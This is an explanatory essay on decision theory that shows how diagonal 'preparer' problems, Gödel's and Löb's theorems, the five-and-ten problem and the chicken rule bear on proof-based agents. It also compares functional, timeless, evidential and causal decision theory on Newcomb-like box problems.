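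The difficulty appears in matching pennies, a simple game in which two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that reads the other's text and prints "heads" or "tails".

If the matcher's program M always halts, some program N beats it. N obtains its own text by Kleene's method, runs M on that text and shows the face opposite to M's output. So no always-halting program for the matcher is a best response to every opponent. This is the construction of D(T) with N in place of the preparer.

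The matcher could use a program that runs N and copies whatever it shows. But then N runs M, M runs N, and neither ever shows a coin. The ordinary rules of matching pennies don't cover this case. If the referee counts no answer as heads for both players, the coins match and the matcher wins. Under that rule the copying program wins against every opponent, because it copies any coin the opponent shows, and if the opponent shows none, both players are counted as heads. If the referee instead counts no answer as heads for the matcher and tails for the mismatcher, the mismatcher wins this game.

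A default of this kind would also save a theory that never halts on D(T). If its followers get the transparent box by default, they receive $1,000 and the opaque box stays empty. In practice, though, someone has to decide when to stop waiting, and a preparer with more time can then defeat the theory, as with U.

### Limits that involve no self-reference

Computable agents also fail in problems that nobody designed with them in mind. Suppose an agent is given a list of programs and offered a prize for each one if it correctly says whether that program will ever stop. One program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians don't know whether it will stop. If the list includes every program, any agent that computes its answers and always gives one will get some of them wrong.

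We can find a question that a particular agent gets wrong by using Turing's method to build a contrary program from the agent's own program. But that program is just one of many on the list, and the prize for each depends only on whether it stops, so the organisers don't need to know anything about the agent. However, no program can determine in every case whether they should pay someone who answered "it runs for ever". In D(T), by contrast, the preparer can always work out what to put in the boxes, as long as T halts.

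In a discounted repeated game, the same players meet again and again, and later payoffs count for less. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that in a large class of these games, some strategies that a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) can follow have no best response that a Turing machine can follow. The class includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. No program can respond perfectly to an opponent using such a strategy, whereas D(T) targets only one theory, and a very simple rival can take the fuller box.

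A rule can also be uncomputable because its input is infinite. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) finds that rational choice rules are not computable for agents who choose from an endless sequence of alternatives. A machine that halts has read only a finite part of the sequence, and a better alternative may come later.

Some payoffs are computable in principle but not in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The standard theory recommends calculating the digit and choosing accordingly, but this is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems rational, even if the digit turns out to be 1. A follower of T in D(T) can't always claim this kind of ignorance, because T may take only a fraction of a second to run, and once it has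 returned its verdict, the follower can work out exactly how much money is in each box.

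## Rules that act only on what they can prove, and the comparison with Gödel

The preparer in D(T) reads a verdict and then makes it a bad one. Requiring proof before acting only partly protects an agent from this. Suppose the agent leaves the opaque box alone unless it can prove, from a list of axioms it has good reason to accept, that the box holds more money. If the axioms are true, nobody can trick the agent into taking an empty box, but a preparer can still get it to leave $2,000 behind. The preparer's method is the one Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that no such list of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic.

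### Gödel's two theorems

Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. S is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

Gödel expressed facts about proofs as facts about numbers. He gave each symbol a code number and turned each formula into a single number by multiplying successive primes, each raised to the code of the corresponding symbol. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) repeats a textbook example in which "0" has the code 6 and "=" has the code 5, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so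 we can always recover the formula. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it can have a number too.

If a program can recognise the axioms of S, a program can also check whether *n* is the number of a proof of formula number *m*. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses this computable relation to let the language of arithmetic describe its own syntax. That language has a formula Prov(*x*) that is true exactly when S has a proof of formula number *x*. We write ⌜A⌝ for the number of formula A, and S ⊢ A for "S proves A".

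The diagonal lemma then provides self-reference. For every formula Q(*x*) there is a sentence C such that

S ⊢ C ↔ Q(⌜C⌝).

In words, S proves that C is true exactly when C's own number has the property Q. The construction resembles the text that reproduces itself. Let *d*(*n*) be the number of the sentence we get by replacing the variable in formula number *n* with *n*. Let B(*x*) be the formula Q(*d*(*x*)), let *b* be its number, and let C be B(*b*). Then C amounts to Q(*d*(*b*)), and *d*(*b*) is C's own number because C is B(*b*).

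If Q is "S does not prove formula number *x*", the lemma gives us a Gödel sentence G, for which

S ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and if S is also sound, it does not prove ¬G either. So S is incomplete. (Soundness is more than the second half needs. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence for which consistency is enough.)

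The second theorem concerns the sentence Con(S), which is ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), or "S does not prove that 0 = 1". An inconsistent system proves everything, so Con(S) states that S is consistent. If S is consistent, it does not prove Con(S).

### A rule that waits for a proof

Let O be the sentence "the opaque box holds more than the transparent one". Our cautious agent takes the opaque box if S proves O, and otherwise takes the $1,000. The preparer puts $2,000 in the opaque box if S does not prove O, and leaves it empty if S does. The diagonal lemma ensures that we can write this down without circularity, and we can let S include the description of the boxes. It follows that

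S ⊢ O ↔ ¬Prov(⌜O⌝),

so O is a Gödel sentence with money attached. We can now work out what happens.

1. Suppose that S proves O.
2. S can check any particular proof, so S also proves Prov(⌜O⌝).
3. But from O and the equivalence, S proves ¬Prov(⌜O⌝).
4. So S proves both a sentence and its negation, and is inconsistent.

So if S is consistent, it does not prove O. The preparer therefore puts $2,000 in the opaque box, and the agent finds no proof and gets $1,000. If S is inconsistent, it proves O along with everything else, so the agent takes the opaque box, which is empty. Either way, the agent takes the box with less money.

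Changing the default makes the outcome worse. Suppose the agent takes the opaque box unless S proves E, "the opaque box is empty". The preparer now empties the box exactly when S does not prove E. By the same four steps, a consistent S does not prove E, so the preparer empties the box. The agent then takes the empty box and gives up $1,000 in plain view, because it lacks a proof that the opaque box is empty.

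We know that the box in the original problem is full if S is consistent. Why can't S work this out too? It can. The four steps use only elementary reasoning about proofs, so S can go through them and prove

Con(S) → O.

If S is consistent, it cannot prove the premise, Con(S). If S proved Con(S), it would also prove O, and the four steps show that S would then be inconsistent. This is the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

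Let S⁺ be S with Con(S) as an extra axiom. S⁺ proves O, so an agent that follows the same rule with S⁺ in place of S takes the opaque box and gets $2,000. But S⁺ is also a formal system, so a preparer can use a new sentence O⁺ and fill the box exactly when S⁺ does not prove O⁺. The agent that uses S⁺ then leaves the $2,000 behind, and an agent that adds Con(S⁺) to S⁺ collects it.

If S is sound, every system in this series is sound, and each collects the money that all the earlier ones missed. If we pool all their axioms, as we did with the patched theories, the pooled system again has a diagonal problem. In 1939 Turing studied how far one can extend such series past the first pooled system.

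The preparer's job is harder here than in D(T). If S has no proof of O, the preparer can't find that out by searching, because the search never ends. The preparer has to assume that S is consistent, which S can't prove, and fill the box on that basis. The agent has the same difficulty with the word "otherwise", because it never finishes checking every proof.

Both can avoid this by agreeing on a limit. The agent searches only proofs of up to a million symbols, and the preparer fills the box if none of these proves the new version of O. The four steps still hold, so if S is consistent, there is no such proof, the box is full and the agent misses it. However, S does prove the new version of O with a longer proof. There are only finitely many strings of up to a million symbols, so a long enough proof can check them all and confirm that none is a proof of the sentence. The agent loses because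 its search limit is too low, not because S is incomplete, and a rival could take the full box with a high enough limit and no new axiom.

### How far the comparison holds

The problem with O resembles D(T) in two ways. In both, a sentence or description refers to itself by quotation, and each repair produces a stronger system or better theory that has its own diagonal problem.

But the two agents fail differently. Everything S proves is true, and the agent that acts only on proofs loses because of a truth that S doesn't prove. A computable theory such as T does return a verdict on D(T), but the verdict is bad.

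The comparison also fails for weak theories. Gödel's theorems apply only to systems with enough arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that a program can decide every sentence in it. Being simple doesn't exempt a decision theory from diagonal problems. The crude theory Always Transparent contains no arithmetic, and its followers still miss the $2,000 in its diagonal problem.

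So the argument against computable theories doesn't need an incompleteness theorem. It is closer to the arguments of Cantor and Turing, which are related to Gödel's. For example, if S were sound and complete, we could decide whether any given program halts by searching S for a proof that it does or a proof that it doesn't, and Turing showed that no program can do this. But this connection doesn't make every diagonal argument an application of Gödel's theorem.

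Livson and Prokopenko make such a comparison strict for Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under this theorem, any method of combining voters' rankings that meets two fairness conditions either sometimes fails to give a result or has a "dictator", a voter whose preferences no result ever contradicts. They define a general kind of structure with a way of encoding expressions and a way of applying an expression to a code. In arithmetic, the expressions are formulas and the codes are Gödel numbers, while in voting, the expressions are elections and the code of an election is its outcome. They then show that Arrow's theorem and Gödel's both correspond to the absence of the same special type of expression. We don't need such a structure for O, because O is already a Gödel sentence. For D(T), we could take the text of the problem as the code and running T on it as the application, but provability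 would have no obvious counterpart.

Contributors to the forum where the argument first appeared disagreed about whether Gödel's theorems apply. One who had appealed to the theorems conceded that this was perhaps not apt. This contributor said that Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert wanted a system in which self-reference was impossible, because it leads to incompleteness or inconsistency, and that Gödel showed they could not have one. The contributor still concluded that decision theories that refer to themselves run into an infinite regress, so there can be no best one, though not quite because of Gödel's theorems.

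The concession seems right, but the new argument is wrong. The program for D(T) shows that self-reference doesn't have to produce a regress. Self-reference isn't enough to defeat a theory, either. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can run the agent's theory on the same problem the agent faces, yet a theory that recommends one box does as well as any. D(T) defeats its target because the preparer reverses the theory's verdict, not because of a regress. The history is also slightly inaccurate, since Hilbert mainly aimed to prove that mathematics is consistent, not to ban self-reference.

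### Lucas and the sentence he can't assert

The problem with O might seem to show that human judgement can do something no formal rule can, because we can see that the box is full and S can't prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows this about minds and machines in general.

Schwarz sets out the basic form of the argument in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. If my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, then the mathematical sentences I accept, together with everything that follows from them, form a system to which the first incompleteness theorem applies. So there is a true sentence G that doesn't follow from anything I accept. But I can see that G is true by going through Gödel's reasoning, so I do accept G, which is a contradiction.

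The weak point is the claim that I can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. Similarly, our four steps show only that the opaque box is full if S is consistent. A person who confidently takes that box has added the premise that S is consistent, and so has S⁺. If a program could list everything that this person would ever accept, there would be another box that the person couldn't prove to be full.

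A well-known reply to Lucas is the sentence "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this statement is true." An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Gödel's incompleteness theorems/Archive 4* credits it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so it seems to be true, and anyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction. We could write a similar sentence for any other philosopher.

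D(T) resembles this sentence in that it names its victim, anyone else can easily do what the victim can't, and replacing the name gives a new victim. It would be odd to call Lucas a worse logician than the rest of us because he couldn't assert a sentence with his name in it, and a defender of T may want to treat the $1,000 shortfall the same way. But Lucas can avoid contradiction by keeping quiet, while followers of T have to take one of the boxes.

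### Proving what each option pays

An agent that looks only for a proof of O takes very little of its situation into account. Vladimir Slepnev and others on the forum gave updateless decision theory a more general form, in which the agent searches for proofs of "if I do *a*, I get *u*" and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Because its description of the world includes its own program, the agent need not know in advance where its decision makes a difference. If another program runs a copy of the agent, as the predictor might in Newcomb's problem, the proof will cover that copy too.

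*Decision Theories*, a series of posts from 2012, introduces the idea through a tournament. Programs meet in pairs to play games for money, and each can read the other's source code and the rules of the game. A natural entry tries to deduce a payoff for every move and, if it can't, plays an equilibrium strategy, one from which neither player would gain by departing alone.

The trouble comes from what "if" means in formal logic. "If A then B" is true unless A is true and B is false, so when A is false, the whole sentence is true whatever B is. If I did not jump out of the window, then "if I jumped out of the window, I flew to the moon" is true in logic, even though "if I had jumped, I would have flown to the moon" is false in ordinary speech. A system that proves I did not jump also proves that if I jumped, I flew to the moon.

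Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and must prove what it gets from each choice. We want it to prove "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $10", then take the $10. But if it takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get $0" is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. An agent that proved this sentence first would seem to have an excellent reason to take the $5, and taking it would make the sentence true.

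This is the five-and-ten problem. The argument so far shows that the bad sentence would be true if the agent acted on it, but not that the agent would find a proof of it. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 supplies the missing step.

### How Löb's theorem leads an agent to take $5

Löb's theorem states:

If S ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it proves anyway, though it might seem that a sound system should be able to prove this for every sentence. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to Con(S), which a consistent S can't prove. This special case is Gödel's second theorem.

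The general theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S doesn't prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to S gives a consistent system, S*. If S proved Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then S* would prove that S does not prove φ. But S fails to prove φ exactly when S* is consistent, and S* can prove this equivalence. So S* would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

Löb's theorem answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H for which S ⊢ H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝). This is a Gödel sentence without the "not", and it seems that H could consistently be either true or false. But S proves that H is true if provable, so by the theorem S proves H.

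Something similar can happen to the agent's choice. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives this for an agent that knows the order in which it will look for proofs. Suppose the agent tries possible payoffs for each option one at a time and keeps the first one that S proves. It starts with $5 for the $5 option and $0 for the $10 option. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the $5".

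1. Suppose that S proves F.
2. Then S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So S proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
4. Since the agent tries $0 first for this option, it finds that proof and records $0.
5. It records $5 for the other option.
6. It therefore takes the $5, and F is true.

S can carry out all of this reasoning about the agent's program, so S ⊢ Prov(⌜F⌝) → F. By Löb's theorem, S proves F. If S is sound, the agent takes the $5. It has made no logical mistake, and every sentence it relied on is true.

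Steps 4 and 5 require S to prove what the agent will find, not just that some proof exists. Benson-Tilsen points out that S can't do this for every agent. If it could, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes the $10, and S would be inconsistent. The risk is therefore to agents that know their own search order, and others may avoid it.

*Decision Theories* describes problems with two quick repairs. The first is to forbid the agent to deduce what it will do. The agent might still deduce an innocent-looking fact about numbers that means the same thing under some coding, and no agent can recognise every such coding. The second is to hope that sensible proofs turn up first because they are simpler. Slepnev showed that a valid proof system can put proofs in a bad order, and another contributor showed that a game with malicious code can mislead an agent even when its proof system puts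 them in a good order. Other programmers in the tournament would have a reason to write such code.

A third suggestion is to give the agent the payoff table and let it deduce only what its opponent will do. This prevents some of the damage, but the agent can no longer safely work out the payoffs from the rules of the game. It might also deduce something misleading about its opponent and betray a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

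### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, suggested that before doing anything else, the agent should check, for each of its options, whether S proves that the agent won't take it. If S proves this about any option, the agent immediately takes that option. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

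Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, worked out what the rule achieves. The model gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will stop. The agent can use it to find out whether S proves a sentence, by asking about a program that searches for a proof. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent doesn't do *a*, for some option *a*, do *a*.
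2. Otherwise, for each option *a*, find a payoff *u* such that S proves "if the agent does *a*, it gets *u*". If there is no such payoff for some option, give up.
3. Do the option with the highest payoff.

If S is sound, step 1 never produces an action. If it did, S would have proved that the agent doesn't do something that the agent then does. So S has no proof that the agent avoids any of its options, which rules out the misleading payoffs. In the five-and-ten problem, S proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" directly from the rules. If S also proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", it would thereby prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which it can't. The agent therefore finds only $5 for one option and $10 for the other, and takes the $10.

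Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. The program for the world runs the agent once to fill the boxes and again to determine which boxes it takes. S can prove from this program alone that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. The chicken rule prevents S from proving any other payoffs, so the agent takes one box.

Slepnev first wrote that a violation would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference matters because a consistent system can still prove something false about the agent. One example is S with the extra axiom that S is inconsistent. If S is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that the enlarged system is consistent too, even though its extra axiom is false. From this axiom, the system proves that every sentence is provable, including "the agent doesn't take option 1". If the agent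 checks option 1 first, the system therefore proves that the agent takes option 1 and not option 2. But when the agent consults the oracle, it finds a proof that it doesn't take option 2 and none that it doesn't take option 1, so it takes option 2.

The chicken rule is a diagonal argument that the agent uses for its own benefit. The agent checks what S proves about it and makes that false, as the preparer does with T. If S is never wrong, it therefore can't prove anything about what the agent will do, just as Turing's H can avoid a wrong answer about the contrary program C only by never answering. This helps the agent, because a proof that it won't take the $10 is what made the misleading payoff possible.

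The order of the search can give the same protection without a separate rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each option in turn, whether S proves that the option leads to it. The agent goes on to the second-best outcome only if it finds no such proof. If S proved that the agent avoids some option, S would also prove that the option leads to the best outcome, and the agent would seem to have a reason to take it.

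Benson-Tilsen proves that in his model, an agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance can guarantee the best result only by being this optimistic, which means starting each option with a figure at least as high as any possible payoff. His theorem shows that the agent's choice depends only on two figures for each option, the true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose again that the agent tries $5 first for the $5 option. If the first figure it tries for the other option is below $5, it takes the $5. If that figure is above $5, even a wrong one such as $7, it takes the $10. With $7, a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10 would lead it to record $7 for that option and then take it, so a sound S contains no such proof.

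### What the chicken rule costs

The protection works only for an agent that is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same search to advise a trivial program that always prints "Low", when "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. Because the program doesn't react to proofs, PA can prove that it never prints "Med", and therefore also that if it prints "Med", the result is 3. The search may then name "Med" as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein therefore doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would happen if an agent chose differently.

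The agent's oracle also makes it much more powerful than any computer. A computable version must be given the rough length of the straightforward proofs about payoffs. If none is longer than L, the agent can first search all proofs up to somewhat more than twice that length. If it finds one that predicts its choice, it chooses differently. Any proof of a misleading payoff that is no longer than L could be combined with the proof of the correct payoff to give such a prediction, and the search would find it. If the search finds no prediction, the agent can safely collect the payoffs and choose.

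Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do, and leaves open whether such an agent would remove the chicken rule from its own program if it could. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take an option gives that option probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on taking it is undefined. The obvious equivalent of the chicken rule is to take any option with probability zero, but in one framework Benson-Tilsen discusses, this may only make the option's probability infinitely small.

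Conditioning on an action can also mislead an agent when the action has only a tiny probability. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays disturbed its hardware. When it conditions on taking the better action, it concludes that its hardware is probably damaged and that it should pay a lot for a repair. This makes the better action look bad, although a working agent that took it would need no repair.

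Even with its oracle, the agent may miss out on money because S can't prove what an option pays. Suppose option 1 pays $10 if S has no proof that the agent avoids option 1, and nothing if S has one. Option 2 always pays $5. If S is sound, there is no such proof, so option 1 pays $10. But S can't prove "if the agent does option 1, it gets $10". If it could, it could also rule out the case in which the agent does option 1 because of the chicken rule and gets nothing. S would then prove that some statement has no proof in S, and hence that S is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent that takes the option with the best proven payoff therefore gets $5.

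The agent also does badly in its own diagonal problem, even though S can prove the payoff of each choice. Here T is the chicken-playing theory, and the preparer has the same oracle. From the description of D(T), S proves that a follower of T gets nothing by taking the opaque box and $1,000 by taking the transparent one. Both sentences follow from the rules of the problem, and neither is misleading in the way that the $0 was. The follower therefore takes the transparent box, and the preparer has put $2,000 in the opaque one.

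## How the choice is linked to the boxes without causing their contents

The opaque box contains $2,000 when the chicken-playing agent walks in, yet S proves that a follower of T who takes that box gets nothing. The preparer has already finished, so the agent can't change what is in the box. The two facts are compatible because of what the contents depend on.

The boxes' contents depend on what T permits, and so does the choice of an agent who follows T. Suppose an agent is certain to follow T but hasn't yet worked out what T permits. For this agent, "I take the opaque box" implies "T permits taking the opaque box", which implies "the opaque box is empty".

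The first step fails for someone who follows a rival theory. Their taking the opaque box shows that the rival theory permits taking it, which need not reveal anything about T. Once they have worked out T's verdict, they know what is in both boxes and learn nothing more from their own choice.

An agent's choice has acausal influence on a fact when the fact depends on the choice but isn't caused by it. A follower's choice has this influence on the contents of the box because both follow from the output of the same procedure. No signal travels back in time to the preparer, though the name may suggest one.

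### One calculation in two places

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares this kind of dependence to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence" on a common function, and it is more than a correlation. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

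Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, argues that an ordinary common cause, such as a shared history of engineering, doesn't explain the match. Suppose Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers, who have never had any contact, each build a device that multiplies and enter 758,439 and 990,452. You haven't done the sum, so you give a probability of one half to the third digit of each answer being even. You then see that the third digit on the Chinese device is odd. If both devices work, the third digit on the Mayan one must be odd too.

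An ordinary causal model wrongly treats the two answers as independent once it includes how each device works and which numbers went in, because any shared history then makes no further difference. It would still give a probability of one half to an even digit on the Mayan device. Altair, following Yudkowsky, adds a variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each device. This "logical node" represents our uncertainty about a mathematical fact. In D(T), T's verdict is such a node, with one arrow to the contents of the opaque box and another to the follower's choice.

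The philosopher John Leslie had written about the same phenomenon in 1991, calling it "quasi-causation". In his example, a person who has a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, and by doing so ensures that the clone kills one too.

### Theories that count the link

Logical decision theories account for this kind of dependence when they compare options. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, adds a logical node for the output of the agent's decision algorithm and connects it to every place where the algorithm runs. It then compares options much as CDT does, except that it varies the logical node instead of one physical act.

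Functional decision theory (FDT), the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, recommends

argmax over *a* of E(U | do(F = *a*)),

where F is the output of FDT for this agent in this situation. The expression do(F = *a*) means that the agent sets F to *a* in its model of the world, recalculates everything that depends on F, and leaves the rest alone. CDT has the same form with the physical act in place of F. As Levinstein and Soares put it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, everything that runs the same function varies together in the scenarios that an FDT agent imagines.

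Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who reason identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does. A follower of FDT cooperates, because both people run the same calculation and so will make the same choice.

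The same structure can arise without a clone. A commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* described an aircraft with three identical autopilots whose commands go to a majority vote. If the other two are working, they outvote the third. An autopilot that treated its output as independent of theirs would therefore rate every command equally. Schwarz, who defends CDT, replied with a version involving three human pilots, in which CDT seems to recommend diverting a safe flight, a result he called perplexing at first glance.

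*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that FDT behaves just like CDT when only the agent's own action depends on its decision function. This is the case when an FDT agent faces a diagonal problem built against another theory. In D(EDT), for instance, the contents of the boxes depend on what EDT recommends, so the FDT agent works out that recommendation and takes the fuller box.

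### Each theory in its own problem

In the problem built against it, FDT considers two possible outputs. If F were "opaque", the preparer, who also runs FDT, would have found that FDT permits the opaque box and left it empty, so the payoff would be $0. If F were "transparent", the payoff would be $1,000. FDT therefore permits only the transparent box, and the preparer puts $2,000 in the opaque box.

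EDT compares the same two amounts for a follower who hasn't yet worked out EDT's verdict. It bases the comparison on what the choice would be evidence for, not on what depends on what.

CDT's verdict depends on *q*, the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. An agent that understands the problem can work out what CDT permits at its own *q*, and from that what the preparer has done.

| The agent's *q* | What CDT permits | What the opaque box contains | The *q* of an agent that works this out |
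|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | only the opaque box | nothing | 0 |
| exactly 0.5 | either box | nothing | 0 |
| below 0.5 | only the transparent box | $2,000 | 1 |

The last entry differs from the first in every row. If the agent starts at 0.7, it moves to 0, then to 1, then back to 0, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar loop in Death in Damascus, but there the agent can settle at the probability that makes CDT indifferent. The agent can't do this in D(CDT), because the preparer empties the box when CDT permits either choice.

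The agent could keep revising forever and never take a box. If it stops, it takes the worse box, because the preparer filled the boxes using the probability at which it stopped.

### An agent that works out its own verdict

EDT looks more stable than CDT, but only while its follower doesn't know EDT's verdict. If an agent deduces that EDT permits only the transparent box, it can also deduce that the opaque box contains $2,000. Taking the opaque box then no longer looks like bad news about its contents, since the agent already knows what they are. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a follower of EDT who sees the million takes both boxes.

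It helps to put numbers on this. Let *v* be the agent's probability that EDT permits only the opaque box, and suppose that otherwise EDT permits only the transparent one. The agent also thinks there is a small probability ε that its hand will slip and take the wrong box. If it finds itself taking the opaque box, either EDT permits that and the box is empty, or its hand slipped and the box is full. The probability that the box is full, given that the agent takes it, is

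(1 − *v*)ε / [(1 − *v*)ε + *v*(1 − ε)].

This is above one half exactly when *v* is below ε. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of slipping (ε) and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that EDT permits taking the opaque box (*v*), taking that box is worth about $46, and EDT recommends the transparent box. If the agent then reflects until *v* is only 0.1 per cent, taking the opaque box is worth about $1,820, and EDT recommends taking it.

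If an agent is nearly certain that EDT rules out the opaque box, then EDT therefore recommends that box to the agent. If the preparer applied EDT to the beliefs the agent held before reflecting, the agent collects $2,000. But if the preparer allowed for the reflection, as the rule of D(EDT) requires, the box is empty, so the agent's near-certainty was misplaced and it gets nothing. If the agent foresees this and concludes that EDT permits the opaque box, EDT recommends the transparent one again, and the agent is in the same loop as a follower of CDT.

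If the agent has no chance of slipping and is certain that it will take the transparent box, the expected payoff conditional on taking the opaque one is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that EDT ignores such options, so the agent takes the transparent box while knowing that the other contains $2,000. In their own example, an agent that is certain it will take $1 rather than $100 has to take the $1.

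Schwarz objects to this reading of EDT. Some theories of probability define probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, and he sees no reason why an option with an undefined value should lose to one with a definite value. If he is right, the result in D(EDT) depends on how the agent revises its beliefs when it supposes that it takes the opaque box. Under that supposition, the box is empty if the agent gives up the belief that EDT forbids taking it, and full if the agent gives up the belief that it is following EDT.

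FDT does not have this difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone in Newcomb's problem who follows FDT, knows that FDT recommends one box, and so is 99 per cent sure that the opaque box contains the million. They say this person still won't take both boxes, because to imagine taking both, the person has to imagine FDT returning a different output, and in that scenario the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty.

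In D(FDT), too, the follower can work out that the opaque box contains $2,000 and still compare $0 with $1,000. FDT's recommendation is the same before and after the deduction, so its verdict is stable, unlike CDT's, but its follower knowingly leaves the $2,000 behind.

### The two boxes of 2012

The first problem in the 2012 post shows the same link in a setting closer to Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000. Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, and has put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent took only B, and nothing if it took both. The real agent may now take only B or both boxes.

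| | Takes only B | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| As a follower of TDT sees it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| As someone sees it who knows that TDT recommends taking only B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

For a follower of TDT, this is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The follower treats the simulated choice and the real one as outputs of the same algorithm, so they take only B and get $1,000,000. Followers of CDT can work out that the simulated agent took only B, so they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Followers of EDT take only one box in Newcomb's problem, but here they can also take both and get $1,001,000, because Omega simulated somebody else.

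The gap is only 0.1 per cent of the prize, but the post's author noted that Omega can put any amount up to $1 million in box A. If A contains $999,999, TDT still recommends taking only B, and everyone else can get nearly twice as much.

An agent that follows EDT may still suspect, before working out what TDT recommends, that TDT reasons much as EDT does. If taking only B would raise its probability that the simulated agent did the same by more than 0.1 percentage points, EDT recommends leaving the $1,000. The suspicion stops mattering once the agent has worked through TDT's reasoning and knows that B is full. So following a different theory isn't always enough to break the evidential link, and the agent may also have to know what the targeted theory recommends.

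### Which agents run the same procedure?

A commenter on the 2012 problem imagined a theory called TDT-prime, which is identical to TDT except for an irrelevant difference that stops Omega from recognising it as a duplicate. The commenter thought TDT-prime would take both boxes and win, and meant this to show that Omega was punishing people for using TDT. Someone replied that Omega simulates TDT whoever walks in, so the result depends on whether TDT-prime counts the simulated agent as a copy of itself, not on what Omega thinks.

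Suppose TDT-prime is TDT with an added comment that doesn't affect how the program runs. If both programs count only exact copies of their own text as themselves, TDT-prime doesn't recognise the simulated agent as itself, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than TDT. Another participant objected that TDT is supposed to look for anything logically equivalent to itself, not for exact copies. In that case, TDT-prime recognises the simulated agent, takes only B and gets $1,000,000.

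Checking whether the two programs give the same answer in this problem doesn't settle the question, because whichever assumption TDT-prime makes turns out to be true. If it assumes that it is equivalent to TDT, it takes only B, as TDT does. If it assumes that it isn't, it takes both boxes, unlike TDT.

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a more general version of this worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not, and asks whether the two run the same algorithm. If that question has no definite answer, then it is also indefinite which parts of the world vary with an FDT agent's decision.

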